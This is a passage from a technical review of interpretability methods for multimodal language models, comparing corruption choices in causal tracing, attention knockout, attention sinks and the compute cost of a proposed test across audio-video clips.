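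All three corruptions also damage pixels, and a 15-point drop leaves most answers unchanged. The comparison didn't include zeroed encoder outputs, mean embeddings or sound, so it can't show what happens when a researcher removes a whole modality or bypasses the encoder.

In a second experiment, Bhutani and colleagues inserted image-token states from a plain grey picture into the clean run and found the layer from which at least half of the answers that depended on the picture survived. They did the same with states from the mildly damaged pictures. The two results differed by only 0.3 to 1.8 layers across the seven models, which suggests that removing the picture completely, rather than damaging it mildly, barely changes where the model finishes reading the image tokens. The comparison is rough, because the grey-picture figures come from the coarser set of layers and from a different selection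 of questions.

None of this shows that the ranking of tokens is equally stable. Bhutani and colleagues ranked individual image tokens, but they pooled those results across the corruptions.

### When a stable result is uninformative

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced vision encoders under two corruptions, blur and the kind of noise used in diffusion image generators. To test whether the tokens with the highest recovery rates cover the object named in the query, they correlated each token's recovery rate with the overlap between its patch and a box around the object.

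The correlation was close to zero under both corruptions, between −0.02 and 0.09 in all six models. In LLaVA-NeXT it changed sign, from 0.042 under diffusion noise to −0.022 under blur. Recovery at the most influential token changed much more:

| Model | Highest recovery, diffusion noise | Highest recovery, blur |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| InternVL | 0.39 | 0.32 |
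| DeepSeek-VL | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SmolVLM (one run) | 0.17 | −0.49 |

LLaVA-1.5 had the highest value under noise and Qwen-2.5 under blur. The values under noise varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.38 for these two models), so the change in ranking is uncertain. Kumar S and colleagues don't report matching the damage, so some of these changes could come from the denominator of the recovery rate.

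They conclude that the weak link between influence and location isn't limited to one corruption. But if the recovery rates of individual tokens were mostly random variation, they would have almost no correlation with location under any corruption. The high values in the table don't rule this out, because the largest of many noisy ratios can also be high. Correlating the tokens' recovery rates under noise corruption with their rates under blur would be more informative. A high correlation would show that the two corruptions identify the same tokens, wherever those tokens are.

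### Cutting attention in an intact clip

Attention knockout leaves the input uncorrupted, so its results can't depend on the choice of corruption. The researcher sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those connections a weight of zero.

Selvakumar and colleagues used it on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni while the model described clips, blocking attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time. On clips with swapped soundtracks, blocking attention from the generated words to the video began to harm the descriptions of the picture at around layer 15. The score fell by about 40% when they blocked it in the final layers. Blocking attention to the audio didn't affect these descriptions. They conclude that information from both modalities reaches the text mainly in deep layers.

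Suharitdamrong and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same model, using multiple-choice questions. They deleted all audio and video tokens after layer 26 of 36, and most of the question's tokens after layer 29. Accuracy on questions about what someone said fell only from 50.25% to 49.75%, so the model's answers evidently no longer depended on the clip by that depth. They suggest that the late integration in captioning may reflect attention to sinks.

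That doesn't fully explain the captioning result, because the descriptions changed when Selvakumar and colleagues cut the attention as well as observing it. The difference between the tasks seems a better explanation, since a caption is much longer than a multiple-choice answer and the model can attend to the clip again as it generates each word. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also acknowledge that captioning may use different routes through the late layers.

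Knockout results also depend on how many layers the researcher cuts. If the window covers seven or nine layers, the tokens can still get the information in the others. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, avoided this by cutting all layers at once in two video-and-text models. They found that visual information enters the text mainly at the answer options, but this method can't show at which layer.

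Knockout can also create unusual states. Attention weights add up to 1, so removing some connections increases the weights on the rest. If 40% of a text token's attention goes to the video, cutting that attention multiplies the token's other weights by 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

If attention knockout and a causal trace agree on a layer, the trace's result is unlikely to be an artefact of using silence or noise as the corruption. Suharitdamrong and colleagues' knockout results provide some support for Jung and colleagues' layer-by-layer trace. But they don't show whether sinks matter more than objects, because the knockout cut attention to whole modalities.

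A trace can be right even if knockout disagrees with it, because knockout tests whether a connection is necessary, while restoration tests whether a state is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that the effect of patching a component and the effect of removing it depend on different quantities, and neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions.

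Bhutani and colleagues cut the text tokens' attention to the picture from a given layer onwards and found the earliest layer at which half of the answers that depended on the picture survived. In LLaVA this was layer 10.09, almost the same as the repair limit of 10.03. In Gemma 4 on MMBench it was 22.25, about four layers before the repair limit of 26.39. This gap probably comes from comparing necessity with sufficiency, not from the corruption, because inserting damaged image states into Gemma's clean run, which also tests necessity, gave 22.04. In the layers between, either the image tokens alone or the text tokens alone could bring the answer back.

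*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* offers another check on an intact clip. It holds the clean run's attention weights fixed and divides each word's logit among the positions the model read from. The parts add up to the logit almost exactly, with an average error of 0.041 over 74,771 generated tokens. But the method credits the position that the model read, not the original source of the information. If a video token has picked up the sound of the ball, its contribution counts as video, so the method can't answer Jung and colleagues' question.

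A more specific knockout could test this without a zeroed or averaged soundtrack. In the squash clip, the researcher would stop the text tokens from attending to the audio in any layer, so that the sound could reach the answer only through the video tokens. One run would also block the video sinks from attending to the audio, and a separate run would block the object tokens instead. If P(squash) fell more when the sinks were blocked, that would support the finding that they have the larger indirect effect.

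### A procedure for comparing corruptions

Researchers usually test this by repeating an experiment with a second corruption method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, repeats its main experiments on text models using mean replacement instead of zeroing, because zero is an arbitrary value. Agreement is reassuring, but disagreement is hard to explain if the corruptions also differ in strength or location, as they did in Jung and colleagues' comparison. A better test varies the method, strength and location separately.

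The comparison should use the same clips and score the same answers, such as "squash" against "tennis", for every corruption. Common filters make this difficult because they depend on the corruption. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* keeps a clip only if the model is right in the clean run and wrong in the corrupted run, and the corruption lowers the answer's probability. With three corruptions, that filter would produce three different sets of clips. Jung and colleagues' filter avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the corrupted run. The random tokens should also stay the same, since drawing new ones can change the averages.

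All the corruption methods should alter the same values. For sound, the two obvious choices are the spectrogram features that enter the encoder and the vectors that leave it. The waveform is a poor choice for mean replacement because unrelated recordings largely cancel out when averaged. The average of 1,000 equally loud recordings has only about 3% of their typical amplitude, which is close to silence.

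To compare the strength of corruptions, the researcher should measure the total effect of each in logits as well as in probability. Bhutani and colleagues used equal drops in accuracy, but two corruptions can lower accuracy equally even if, on the questions the model now gets wrong, one leaves the correct answer half a logit behind the wrong one and the other leaves it four logits behind. Corruptions with the same average effect in logits can also differ across clips. One may take 4 logits from half of the clips and nothing from the rest, while another takes 2 from every clip.

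Matching total effects is easy with noise, because its strength is adjustable, but zeroing a soundtrack is close to all or nothing. Turning the volume down to 1% lowers Whisper's features by 1 but leaves their pattern intact, apart from the faintest parts, so the sound may remain easy to recognise. One can instead leave zeroing and mean replacement at full strength and run noise at two strengths, one matching the total effect of zeroing and the other matching that of mean replacement. If the trace changes between the two noise levels as it does between zeroing and mean replacement, the strength of the damage is enough to explain the difference between those two methods.

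Each noise draw needs its own corrupted run, and all restored runs compared with that run should use the same draw. Similarly, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws each random replacement in GPT-2 small once and uses it for both of the states it compares. Suppose P(squash) has a standard deviation of 10 points across draws, and its values in the corrupted and restored runs have a correlation of 0.95 when both use the same draw. The indirect effect then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points per draw, compared with 14.1 if the two runs use different draws.

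**Rankings.** Comparing sizes alone would miss a reversal such as the one between sinks and objects. Comparing a few token sets is cheap, but a ranking of all 1,440 video tokens would need 1,440 restored runs for each corruption. Bhutani and colleagues used a cheaper estimate:

score of token *i* = (clean state − corrupted state) · gradient

The dot stands for the dot product, and the gradient measures how the log-probability of the clean answer responds to small changes in the corrupted state. One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens. A researcher could compute these scores under each corruption and correlate them. For the squash clip, the scores have to be computed at a later layer, because the video tokens enter the first layer with the same states in both runs. The scores are only linear approximations, so patching some of the highest-ranked tokens would be a sensible check.

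A paired test measures how much the gap between sinks and objects changes within each clip when the corruption changes. In the audio-dominant clips, sinks led objects by 1.2 points under zeroing and trailed by 0.5 under mean replacement, a change of 1.7 points. If the per-clip changes had a standard deviation of 12 points across the 349 clips, the 95% interval for their mean would be about 0.4 to 3.0 points. That would show that the corruption affected the comparison, even if it remained unclear whether objects lead under mean replacement. Resampling whole clips, with all their noise draws and token sets, gives such an interval without assuming a normal distribution. Bhutani and colleagues did this with images, using 1,000 resamples.

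An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two results agree. When Bhutani and colleagues compared knockout with restoration, they set an equivalence margin of two layers in advance and called the results equivalent only if the whole interval was within it. The results for LLaVA met this criterion, but those for Qwen2-VL were inconclusive, even though the average difference was only 1.16 layers.

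### What the test costs

A test could apply three corruption methods at two places, with ten draws for noise, the number Pradhan and Goley used. It could restore five token sets: all video tokens, object tokens, sinks, cross-modal sinks and random tokens. Each corrupted input would then need one corrupted run and five restored runs, one for each token set.

| | Corrupted inputs per clip | Passes per clip |
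|---|---|---|
| Clean run | – | 1 |
| Zeroing, two places | 2 | 12 |
| Mean replacement, two places | 2 | 12 |
| Noise, two places, ten draws each | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 24 | 145 |

For 349 clips, this comes to 50,605 passes. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni took an average of 2.29 seconds to process a prompt. At that speed, running the passes one after another would take about 32 hours, though the 7-billion-parameter model would be slower. Adding the second noise strength at one place brings the total to 71,545 passes. A control that copies the corrupted run's own states back into it adds only 480 passes if run on 20 clips. The specific knockout described above adds three passes per clip, or 1,047 in all.

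Noise accounts for 120 of the 145 passes, and ten draws may be more than the averages need. If the true effect varies between clips with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between draws with the 3.2 points from the earlier example, the standard error over 349 clips is 0.538 points with ten draws and 0.544 with three. Three draws would cut the total to 21,289 passes, leaving compute for more clips. More draws are useful if noise affects some clips very unevenly or if the results for individual clips matter.

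### Method, place or strength

Jung and colleagues' results for sinks and objects fit several explanations. The table shows each explanation's idealised predictions for how many points sinks lead objects by in audio-dominant clips. "Input" means the features entering the encoder, and "output" means the vectors leaving it. The last column is for input noise that has the same total effect as mean replacement at the output.

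| Cause of the reversal | Zeroing, input | Mean, input | Zeroing, output | Mean, output | Matched noise, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Place | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Strength of damage | 1.2 | Depends on its total effect | Depends on its total effect | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Jung and colleagues measured the results in two of the columns, zeroing at the input and mean replacement at the output. These results are the same in every row, so only the other three columns can distinguish between the explanations.

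Zeroing the encoder's output is probably the most useful test to add. If sinks still have larger indirect effects than objects, and the total effect is similar to that of mean replacement, then bypassing the encoder can't explain the reversal, and the average vector becomes the most likely cause. If objects have the larger effects, the location of the corruption is enough to explain the reversal.

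Mean replacement at the input is less informative for sound. Whisper's features average about zero over its training data, so replacing them with the mean may be nearly the same as zeroing them. Either the corruption method or the place where it is applied could then explain a lead of 1.2 points in that column. Results could also suggest that the reversal requires a particular combination of method and place, for instance if objects overtake sinks only when mean vectors replace the encoder's output.
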